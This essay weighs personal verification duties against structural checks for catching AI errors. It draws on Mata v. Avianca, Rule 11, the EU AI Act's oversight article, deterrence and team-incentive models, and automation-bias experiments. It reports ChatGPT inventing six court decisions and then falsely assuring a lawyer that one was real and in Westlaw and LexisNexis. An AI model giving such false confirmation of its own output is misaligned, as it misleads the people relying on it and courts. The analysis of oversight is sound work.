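# Individual verification duties versus structural controls for catching AI errors

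## The two approaches and the errors they are meant to catch

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce fluent text that sometimes contains errors, including court decisions that do not exist, invented quotations, and real studies cited for findings they do not contain. Organisations that use these systems have two broad ways to catch such errors before they do harm. They can make a particular person answerable for checking the output, or they can build checks into the process that takes work from draft to use. Hospitals and scientific journals face the same choice as courts, but the legal cases are unusually well documented because judges publish their findings when someone files invented authorities. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports, from a public database, that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated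 material.

### Mata v. Avianca

The standard example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. The airline replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international carriage by air. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, researched a response. Schwartz's firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main legal databases, and its subscription to a third service, Fastcase, gave limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and then to supply cases. It produced six fake decisions, with judges' names,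 docket numbers and passages of legal analysis.

Schwartz had no right to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document, under penalty of perjury, and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not read any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz after working with him for more than twenty-five years. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. The judge searched too, could not find several of them, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz drafted an affidavit attaching excerpts of the invented opinions, and LoDuca swore to it. The lawyers did not admit where the cases had come from until 25 May.

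In the best-known part of the affair, Schwartz used ChatGPT to check its own work. He typed "Is Varghese a real case", referring to one of the six, and the chatbot replied that it was and that Westlaw and LexisNexis both carried it. Most retellings make the timing seem clearer than it is. His first affidavit implied that he had asked before submitting the cases to the court. A later declaration placed the exchange after the judge had raised the prospect of sanctions, and Schwartz said that by then he suspected the answer would be false. Castel counted the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

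Schwartz also made a better check but ignored the result. He entered the citation for *Varghese* into a site that displays reported decisions and could not find the case. Castel could not tell whether this happened before the March filing or only before the April affidavit, but either way, Schwartz then made a submission to the court without disclosing the failed search. He testified that it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. When Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases either, he thought the decisions might be unpublished or hard to get.

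Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion, enclosing the sanctions order. He did not order training because the firm had already arranged some. The firm had also expanded its Fastcase subscription.

### Where common arrangements fall

An *individual verification duty* is a rule that makes a named person answerable for checking AI output before anyone uses it, with a penalty if they do not. A *structural control* is a check built into the workflow or system that does not rely on one person's vigilance. *Mata* involved an individual duty but very little structural control. LoDuca was plainly answerable for the filing, but the court's electronic filing system still accepted it. An old check in American litigation, an opponent with a reason to read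 closely, caught the errors, but only after the brief had reached the court and at the opponent's expense.

Real arrangements often mix the two approaches, and it is useful to classify them by what happens when the responsible person does not check. Under a signing rule, the error goes through, and a penalty may follow if somebody finds it later. A supervisor's duty applies the same rule to a senior person, who answers for work that others did. The error still goes through if that person is too busy to check or trusts the work without checking it.

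Firm policies and training usually rely on individual duties, although they look structural because the organisation issues them and they apply to everyone. *Verify, Guide, Train* (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, 2026) advises law firms to adopt written protocols under which lawyers verify AI output, tell their supervisors when they have used AI, and periodically attest that they are using it properly. Each of these steps depends on a lawyer remembering and bothering to do it, and an attestation records only that someone claims to have checked. The paper also says that firms must monitor and enforce their guidelines. Monitoring could become a structural control if, for instance, a colleague pulled a sample of briefs and tested the citations.

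Courts have taken a similar route with certification. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require that filings include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This may prompt some people to check who would otherwise have forgotten, but a lawyer can still sign the verification without checking.

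A required second reader is closer to a structural control, because two people must miss an error before it gets out. How much this adds depends on what the second reader has to do. In *Mata*, two lawyers handled the document, and the second, LoDuca, read it for "flow" and signed it. A rule requiring him to open every cited case, without relying on the first lawyer's word, would have been a different control from his signature.

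An automatic citation lookup does the search, but someone still has to act on the result. Schwartz's own search correctly found no match, but he found reasons to discount that. With blocked submission, a filing system could refuse any brief containing a citation that it cannot match to a real case until someone supplies the decision, so a failed search could not simply be ignored. Because no database holds every decision, such a system would produce *false alarms*, correct items that a checker wrongly flags. People would need a way to override it, and deciding when to do so would again depend on individual judgement.

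### The legal basis of the individual duty

In American federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is much older than generative AI. Anyone who signs or files a paper, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that its legal contentions have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The certification is to the best of that person's knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a case after learning that it may not exist can violate the rule again. Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance, and faulted the lawyers for failing to act as gatekeepers.

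Rule 11 is aimed at failure to inquire more than at mistakes, and an incorrect statement of law does not by itself violate it. The standard also depends on who raises the problem. Castel explains that, under the law of the federal appeals court above him, a judge who proposes sanctions without a request from the other side must find subjective bad faith. If the opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, after which the judge need only find that the lawyer's statement was objectively unreasonable. Castel acted on his own initiative in *Mata*. He found bad faith because LoDuca made no inquiry and Schwartz kept silent about the case he could not find, and he said that poor and sloppy research would merely have been unreasonable. He added that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had come clean soon after Avianca's brief.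 A lawyer who made some effort, missed a subtle error and corrected it promptly would be hard to punish under this standard.

Under Rule 11, a court that sanctions a lawyer must also hold the lawyer's firm jointly responsible, unless the circumstances are exceptional. This gives firms a financial reason to build better checks, though the rule lets them decide what those checks should be.

The American Bar Association's ethics committee applied lawyers' general professional duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory. In the passages that Robinson and colleagues quote, the committee concluded that duties to the court require lawyers to review AI output before submitting it, including checking citations and correcting errors of law and fact. The duty therefore covers every kind of error the output might contain, not just citations to cases that don't exist. It explicitly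 depends on lawyers' attention, since the committee wrote that technological competence "presupposes that lawyers remain vigilant".

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law focuses on the system and the organisations around it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education or access to essential services, and AI in certain regulated products. It divides the work between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people in charge of oversight must be able to interpret the output, override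 it and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 also names *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Providers must supply the system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, but they doubt that it places the duty on the right party. The bias arises at the deployer, while the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider alone. Workload and organisation, which the provider does not control, also contribute to the bias. The duty is also hard to enforce, because to prove that an overseer deferred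 too much, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody can know that. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether awareness is enough and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly.

Their doubts fit the distinction between duties and structures. Article 14 takes a structural approach in placing its obligations on organisations, but its awareness clause, much like a training course, still relies on a person who knows about the problem to resist it. The article's one firm control is that when a remote biometric identification system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

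None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, but they softened a related duty on providers and deployers, who previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate and now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. A lawyer who drafts a brief with a general chatbot would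 ordinarily fall outside Article 14 even after it takes effect, because the Act's high-risk category for the administration of justice concerns systems that courts use.

### Sorting errors by what catches them

Whether an individual duty or a structural control works better depends partly on the error. Hicks, writing for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, sorts AI's legal mistakes by what can catch them. The table below also sorts errors this way, adds misquotation, and takes its examples from *Mata*, where nearly every kind appeared.

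| Error | Example from *Mata* | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | *Varghese*, a decision that the clerk of the supposed court confirmed was not authentic | A lookup |
| Misquotation | *Varghese* "quotes" a real Supreme Court decision, *El Al v. Tseng*, for words that are not in it | The text of the cited case |
| Misrepresented source | *Varghese* cites *In re Rimstat* on bankruptcy; the real decision is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct | A careful reading of the cited case |
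| Overturned authority | None identified | A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a case |
| Weak argument or bad judgement | ChatGPT advised that the time limit depends on the country of the lawsuit; courts have generally read the treaty as seeking uniformity | Expertise |

Even errors in the easiest row can get past a database lookup. The fake *Petersen* decision carried the citation of a real, unrelated case, *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, so a lookup that checked only whether a case exists at that citation would have passed it. The lookup has to compare the names as well. Lexis now treats an invented name on a real citation as a separate category. Databases can also take in fake cases. According to the UNC Law Library, Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his order as a warning, and both Westlaw and Lexis at first included it as text with working links, then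 removed it within a few days.

A larger limit is that a lookup cannot show whether a real case supports the point it is cited for. In *Mata*, Castel noted that the real authorities in the March filing, apart from one decision and part of another, did not support the propositions the lawyers cited them for. A perfect lookup would have removed the six invented cases and left a brief that was still mostly unsupported. Errors further down the table look increasingly like ordinary legal writing. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, which can happen even when every cited case is real.

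An individual duty in principle covers every error in the table, because the person who signs is responsible for the whole document. An automatic control covers only the errors someone has written a test for, but it can run that test on every filing, including those whose authors were tired or too trusting. Controls that use people, such as a second reader, can catch errors further down the table but take much more time.

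Automatic checks carry their own risk, because a lookup is an automated aid and people may defer to it. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, in experiments for decades, and they divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A *commission error* is following wrong automated advice when better information was available, as Schwartz did when he stood by *Varghese* after his own search had failed. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A lawyer makes this error if they see that every citation in a draft has passed the lookup and so never open the cases to find out what they held.

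## What theory predicts about blame, incentives and repeated checks

Opening every case cited in a draft takes hours, and someone who skips this check may never be penalised. Deterrence theory, which studies how penalties change behaviour, predicts that people will check when they expect to be worse off if they don't. Under this theory, an individual verification duty encourages checking by raising the expected penalty for skipping it.

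### The deterrence calculation

Suppose checking a brief costs $600 of a lawyer's time, 5% of briefs contain a fabrication, and courts or opponents catch 20% of those. A lawyer who files without checking has a 1% chance of getting caught (0.05 × 0.20). With a fine of $5,000, the sum Castel imposed in *Mata*, the expected cost of not checking is $50, a twelfth of the cost of checking. A lawyer who thought only about the fine would skip the check. The penalty would have to reach $60,000 ($600 ÷ 0.01) for the expected fine to equal the cost of checking. If the lawyer's check misses 30% of fabrications, it removes only 70% of the risk, and the break-even penalty rises to about $86,000.

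Better detection has the same effect as a larger fine. If someone caught every fabrication, the break-even penalty would fall to $12,000. For society as a whole, a fully reliable $600 check on every brief saves more than it costs only if the average fabrication does more than $12,000 of damage to clients, opponents and courts.

One reply is that the fine is only a small part of what a sanctioned lawyer loses. Bryan Garner, who writes on legal language for the *ABA Journal*, points out that lawyers cannot insure against damage to their reputation. In the example, lost clients and embarrassment would close the gap if they amounted to a loss of just $55,000. That is plausible for a lawyer with an established practice, but less so for someone about to retire, or for a person who represents themselves in a single case and has no professional reputation to protect. In the formal model in *Agentic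 AI and Hallucinations* (2025), people likewise put more effort into verification when they place more weight on the future.

Legal scholars and economists disagree about whether these combined losses are enough to keep lawyers checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) classes law as a field where they are, because sanctions mean lawyers lose more by not checking than by checking. But its evidence is that courts have imposed sanctions and certification orders, which does not show that lawyers now check. Rodriguez (2026), a legal scholar who reviewed Rule 11 decisions on AI fabrications, finds the courts' approach inconsistent and concludes that sanctions have failed to deter. Both could be partly right if penalties keep most lawyers careful but a minority think the risk is too small to matter.

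Deterrence depends on the risk that the lawyer perceives. A lawyer like Schwartz, who did not suspect that ChatGPT could invent a case, expects no penalty, however large the fine. Publicity about sanctions may therefore do more by making lawyers aware of the problem than by frightening them.

Another reply is that checking need not cost $600. If an automatic lookup costs $5 and catches every fabrication, the break-even penalty drops to $500, so a $5,000 fine is ten times what is needed. The lookup is also worth running whenever the average fabrication does more than $100 of damage. This argument is strong only for errors that a lookup can find. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), includes only non-existent citations and mismatched case names in that category.

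A cheap lookup may even weaken a lawyer's incentive to read the cited cases. If it removes 95% of fabrications, the expected fine for a lawyer who does nothing further falls from $50 to $2.50, while careful reading still costs hundreds of dollars. Courts could restore the incentive by punishing misrepresented sources as severely as invented ones. Rule 11 makes that difficult, because a lawyer who misreads a real case after a reasonable inquiry has not broken the rule.

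Employers can reward checking instead of punishing errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and verify the result. In one numerical example, the employer adds a reward equal to a fifth of the cost of verification. More workers then verify what they delegate, and fewer produce worse work with AI than without it, although the benefit varies with their abilities. The reward works only if the employer can observe the checking itself, not just a signed certificate.

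### When liability belongs with the organisation

A firm can observe checking more easily than a court can, for instance through database logs that record which cases a lawyer opened. This is one reason to make the firm liable as well as, or instead of, the person who signed.

In the simplest economic models, it makes no difference whether the employee or the employer is liable. If employees could pay any fine and bargain freely over their terms, the employer would bear the cost either way, because nobody would accept the risk without extra pay. The law and economics literature prefers organisational liability when those assumptions fail, most obviously when individuals cannot pay. Suppose a junior lawyer has $40,000 in savings and skipping a check carries a 1% chance of a fine. The lawyer can lose at most $40,000, so the expected fine is at most $400, which is too little to justify a $600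 check. Even a million-dollar fine would not change this, although fear for their career may still make the lawyer careful.

The organisation also controls the tools and the workload. Suppose a citation-checking system costs $20,000 a year. A lawyer who files 30 briefs a year would pay about $667 per brief, while a firm that files 4,000 would pay $5. Firms can also choose between AI models, which a junior lawyer rarely does. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* gives a numerical example in which buying a more reliable model at a higher fee is sometimes better than checking a cheaper one more thoroughly. If a partner has assigned a junior lawyer too many briefs, fining the junior lawyer does not create more time to check them, but fining the firm gives the partner a reason to assign fewer.

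Organisational liability also has limits. It adds nothing for a lawyer who practises alone, because the organisation and the individual are the same person. A firm may also respond to liability by adopting a written policy that requires employees to verify everything, without changing their workload. When an error gets through, the firm may then blame whoever broke the policy.

Even a well-run firm may spend too little on checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models organisations that deploy AI as paying the full cost of their verification but receiving only a small part of the benefit, because the resulting tools, precedents and safety knowledge help everyone. Whenever liability is imperfect, they therefore verify less than would be best for society. The model covers AI deployment in general, but the same reasoning applies to citation checking. A lookup that a court or non-profit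 runs for everybody avoids this problem, because no single firm has to justify the expense.

### Shared responsibility in teams

The same difficulty arises inside a firm when several people work on one brief. The classic analysis is Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Its opening theorem, as Rasmusen (1987) restates it, is that no contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can get them to choose efficient levels of effort.

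Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* model a team whose members each choose an effort *a*ᵢ at a private cost *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) and together produce an output *x*. Only the output is observable, so each member's pay *s*ᵢ(*x*) must be based on *x* alone. These payments must add up to *x*.

- Efficiency requires each member to work until a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to output: ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).
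- A self-interested member stops when the extra effort costs as much as it adds to their own share: *s*ᵢ′(*x*) × ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).
- The two conditions agree only if *s*ᵢ′(*x*) = 1 for everyone, so that each member receives the whole of every extra dollar.
- Because the shares add up to *x*, the values of *s*ᵢ′(*x*) add up to 1. With two or more members they cannot all equal 1.

Sharing losses has the same effect as sharing output. Suppose two lawyers would together lose $90,000 if a court caught a fabrication in their brief. If the chance of that is 1%, a $600 check is worthwhile because it saves the pair $900 on average. But if they split the loss equally, whoever checks spends $600 to save an average of $450 of their own money, so neither checks.

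Holmstrom's solution is an outsider who can impose penalties or pay rewards that do not add up to the team's output. He suggests that this gives firms with partly separate owners an advantage over partnerships, a common form for law firms. A court can act as this outsider by charging each lawyer the full $90,000, which makes the check worthwhile for either of them. A single joint penalty, like the one in *Mata*, helps ensure payment, but the parties can still divide the sum among themselves, which also divides the incentive to check.

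Another solution is to name one person, which provides an economic argument for individual duties. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, analyse when declaring a single person responsible solves a free-rider problem. If the whole $90,000 falls on one lawyer, that lawyer has $900 at stake and will pay for the check. Rasmusen opens with a passage in which Mark Twain credits the safety of French railways to the certainty that somebody would suffer for every accident. But concentrating the penalty on one person removes the incentive for everyone else, including those who chose the tools and set the deadline.

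Courts have sometimes spread responsibility more widely. One court sanctioned three lawyers although only one had knowingly used ChatGPT, finding that the other two had failed as supervisors. *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), a commentary from EDRM, an organisation for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, questions whether deterrence justified such broad sanctions, given that the motions stated the law correctly and the opponent suffered no substantive prejudice. On Holmstrom's analysis, there is a case for punishing the supervisors even though they did not know about the AI, because if ignorance protected them, they would have a reason not to ask about it.

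### The arithmetic of repeated checks

A second reader can catch errors that the first overlooks, but how many depends on whether the two tend to overlook the same ones. If each reader has a *miss rate* of 30%, meaning that they fail to catch 30% of real errors, and their misses are independent, then together they miss 9%. A third such reader would bring this down to 2.7%. These figures depend on independence, which is often absent because checkers have *correlated misses*, meaning that they overlook the same errors.

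| Arrangement | Calculation | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 0.30 | 30% |
| Two independent readers | 0.30 × 0.30 | 9% |
| The second reader trusts the first half the time | 0.30 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30) | 19.5% |
| Both readers struggle with the same hard errors | 0.75 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.90² | 21% |
| Both readers relax to a 45% miss rate, and the second trusts the first half the time | 0.45 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45) | 32.6% |

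The simplest reason for two readers' misses to be correlated is that the second reader trusts the first. In this example, each reader misses 30% of the errors they check, and the second accepts half of the first reader's work unchecked. Out of 100 errors, the first reader misses 30. The second accepts 15 of those unchecked and misses 4.5 of the other 15, so 19.5 get through. In general, two readers with the same miss rate *m* together miss a share *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*) of errors, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. In the example, *ρ* is 0.5, the share of the time that the second reader trusts the first. A second reader who always trusts the first catches none of the errors the first missed, as happened when LoDuca signed Schwartz's research.

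Readers can also miss the same errors without ever speaking to each other. Suppose three-quarters of errors are easy and each reader misses 10% of them, while the rest are hard and each reader misses 90%. Each reader misses 30% of errors overall, but the pair still misses 21%, because both tend to miss the hard ones. A third reader of the same kind lowers this only to about 18%. A different kind of check helps more, even a mediocre one. If the second check missed half of all errors, but independently of the first reader, the two together would miss only 15%. Combining a lookup with a person who reads the cases therefore makes more sense than having two people skim them.

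The last row of the table adds the incentive problem. People tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, notes that this also happens when people share a task with an automated system. If two readers relax because each knows the other is there, and the second sometimes trusts the first, they can miss more errors together than one careful reader working alone. Without that trust, they would have to relax more to do this much harm, because two independent readers do worse than one careful reader only when each misses more than about 55% of errors.

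### Reason's person and system approaches

The psychologist James Reason described layered checks against accidents with a "Swiss cheese" model that has become standard in safety work. Each defence is a slice with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts two explanations for why errors get through. The *person approach* attributes them to an individual's forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, and responds with discipline, retraining, new written procedures and threats of litigation. The *system approach* assumes that people will make errors even in the best organisations, and tries to change their working conditions and build defences. It distinguishes *active failures*, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the work, from *latent conditions*, such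 as time pressure or inadequate equipment, which may go unnoticed for years.

In *Mata*, LoDuca's failure to read the cases was an active failure. The firm's limited access to federal cases was a latent condition, which helps explain why Schwartz turned to ChatGPT. Latent conditions also help explain correlated misses, because the same deadline can make the drafter, the second reader and the supervisor all careless.

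Reason has two main objections to the person approach. Blame discourages people from reporting mistakes and near misses, and an organisation that does not hear about them cannot find its recurring traps. Blame also treats errors as the personal failings of a few, although similar circumstances tend to provoke similar errors in different people, and the best people often make the worst ones. The courts' experience fits the second objection reasonably well. Hicks counts more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, a pattern that looks like a recurring trap and is hard to attribute to a few unusually bad lawyers.

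The evidence in Reason's article is less decisive than its influence might suggest. He cites a finding that some 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless, but that figure may not hold for lawyers who sign documents they have not read. He also draws on studies of nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. Researchers chose these organisations for their very good safety records, so it is hard to tell which of their habits made them safe. Reason also still sees a place for blame. He argues for a "just culture", in which everyone understands which acts are blameless and which are blameworthy.

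### Responsibility without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes people whom the public blames for failures they could barely influence. She compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a *moral crumple zone* protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, which made the accident worse. No control-room instrument directly showed the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. News coverage still focused on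 human error, and a presidential commission recommended better control-room design but wrote that only human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident.

Case studies cannot show how common this pattern is, but a survey experiment on partly automated cars suggests that the tendency is more general. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants read about a crash and rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer on a scale from 0 to 100. They mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash.

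Elish's idea does not fit *Mata* very well. LoDuca had weeks to look for six cases, and his opponents discovered the problem by looking for them. The idea fits better when a reviewer has a few seconds for each item, cannot see the underlying records, or has no authority to reject the system's output.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that governments often put people in this position. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. He found that most research contradicts their central assumption, that people can reliably oversee algorithms. He also argues that the policies do harm, because including a human makes a flawed system seem safe to adopt and leaves someone to blame when it fails.

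Green's example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green would require an agency to justify its choice of algorithm in writing and give evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the system.

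Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. As he says, judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, and the person deciding cannot look up the answer. Fabricated citations are different because checking whether a case exists is much easier than researching the law from scratch. His critique is more persuasive for errors of judgement, where the reader must decide whether an argument is sound with no record to consult.

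A heavy workload can cancel the advantage of an easy check. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that time pressure and productivity targets can make deferring to the AI a rational choice, turning oversight into "procedural theater". Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as an inequality in which substantive review is possible only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the reviewers' available time. An institution can keep the load within that limit by restricting what it accepts, which an individual reviewer cannot do.

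### How much the human contributes

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to put a number on the human's part in such arrangements. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, used information theory to define a person's share of causal responsibility. For a system that gives one of two signals, the formula is

Responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

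where *X* is the person's action and *Y* is the system's signal. *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the person's actions, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the unpredictability that remains once the signal is known. Someone who always follows the system scores 0, and someone whose actions have no relation to its signals scores 1. If a system shows red and green equally often, a person who departs from either signal one time in twenty has a share of about 29%. At one time in a hundred, the share is about 8%.

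In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the measure on 60 students who played quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be taller, but the two groups overlapped in height, so the students could not be certain. A red or green light showed how an automated system classified the item. The more accurate system correctly classified 87% of defective items and 87% of intact ones.

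When the students had trouble seeing the difference and the system was accurate, their best strategy would have given them 12% of the responsibility, but their actual share was 46%. They overrated their own ability and overrode the system too often, and would have done better to follow the light every time. When the students were good at the task and the system was poor, their actual share was 85%, close to the 87% their best strategy would have given them.

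A high score therefore does not indicate good oversight, because the formula counts harmful interference as a contribution. The students in the experiment also had nothing to consult except the rectangle. A lawyer who opens a cited case gets information that the draft lacks, and can use it to correct a model that is much better at legal research in general. A lawyer who only rereads the draft to judge whether it sounds right is closer to the students' position. That lawyer should contribute less as models improve, even if the signature implies otherwise.

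*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) also tested whether outsiders recognise how little the human contributes. In the study, 30 students did the inspection task while another 30 watched. With the accurate system, observers rated the human's responsibility at 3.1 on a seven-point scale, while those doing the task rated it at 2.5. With the poor system, the ratings were 4.2 and 4.5. Observers' ratings thus varied less with the quality of the system, but across both systems the two groups did not differ significantly. An earlier Douer and Meyer study of a factory control room, cited in the paper, gives stronger support for the idea that outsiders overrate the human's responsibility. Managers there held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified.

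If judges and employers make the same mistake, they will punish people for justified trust in a system. A rule based only on outcomes encourages this. A reasonable-inquiry standard, such as the one in Rule 11, leaves room to avoid it.

### The defence of personal responsibility

Defenders of personal responsibility can accept much of this criticism and still hold that many failures to check are ordinary negligence. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow an automated system without consulting readily available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which people follow it despite knowing of such evidence. The philosophers associate the weak form with negligence and regard the strong form as an unwarranted surrender of judgement, which conflicts with a duty to exercise human judgement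 when the stakes are high.

Schwartz, who stood by *Varghese* after failing to find it, is a clear example of the strong form. LoDuca relied on a colleague rather than directly on a machine, but he was negligent in much the same way because he didn't open a single case. Neither man needed better tools or unusual vigilance to catch the error. A system that excused them would also give other lawyers less reason to make a quick and obvious check.

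Another argument is that somebody must be able to explain and correct a decision. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026), a position paper on human-AI collaboration, gives the example of a peer reviewer who submits AI-generated objections that they cannot evaluate. A record of AI use would show where the objections came from, but nobody could defend them if the paper's authors replied. Ye proposes checkpoints at which a named person must understand a judgement, endorse it and accept responsibility for its consequences. Ye does not test whether these checkpoints reduce errors, but they would cover work that lookups leave out, such as deciding whether a real case supports an argument.

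Structural controls also need specific people responsible for acting on what a lookup flags and for noticing if it stops working. Otherwise, Holmstrom's free-rider problem returns.

This defence applies to people who have the time, information and authority to check. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. In such cases, any negligence lies with whoever set the workload, and penalising the person who signed would not remove the cause.

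## Experiments on people who check automated advice

People sometimes fail to check automated advice even when they have the time, information and authority to do so. Much of the early evidence comes from simulated cockpits, where researchers can decide in advance when an automated aid will be wrong and then count how often people notice. In *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes five studies from a programme run with NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s.

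### NASA's monitoring experiment

In the first study, 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The eight flights included 100 such events. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events on the screen and told them what to do.

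The experimenters made the aid fail on 12 of the 100 events. On six it gave no alert, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The aid was therefore 94% reliable both at giving alerts and in its instructions. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate. To check the aid, the students only had to glance at another part of the same screen.

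Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without an alert, or 41%, while students who never had an aid missed 0.18, or 3%. Both groups had the same gauges and faced the same events, so the aid caused most of these omission errors. The aided students also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly half followed five or six.

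The students knew that the aid made mistakes. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, and both guesses were too low. This general knowledge was not enough to make them look at the gauges.

The students' answers to a questionnaire suggest another explanation. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This pattern is consistent with diffusion of responsibility, but the students answered after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they did. In the programme's second study, two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone.

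### Why the aid still raised total scores

Despite these errors, the students with the aid did better overall. In Skitka's data, they responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gives no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
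| Aid gives a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid got full marks in the third row because they had no wrong instructions to follow. They did better on the six events in the second row than on the 88 in the first, probably because any button press counted as noticing the problem on those six, while the other 88 required the right button. The same scoring rules applied to both groups, so scoring does not explain the gap between them.

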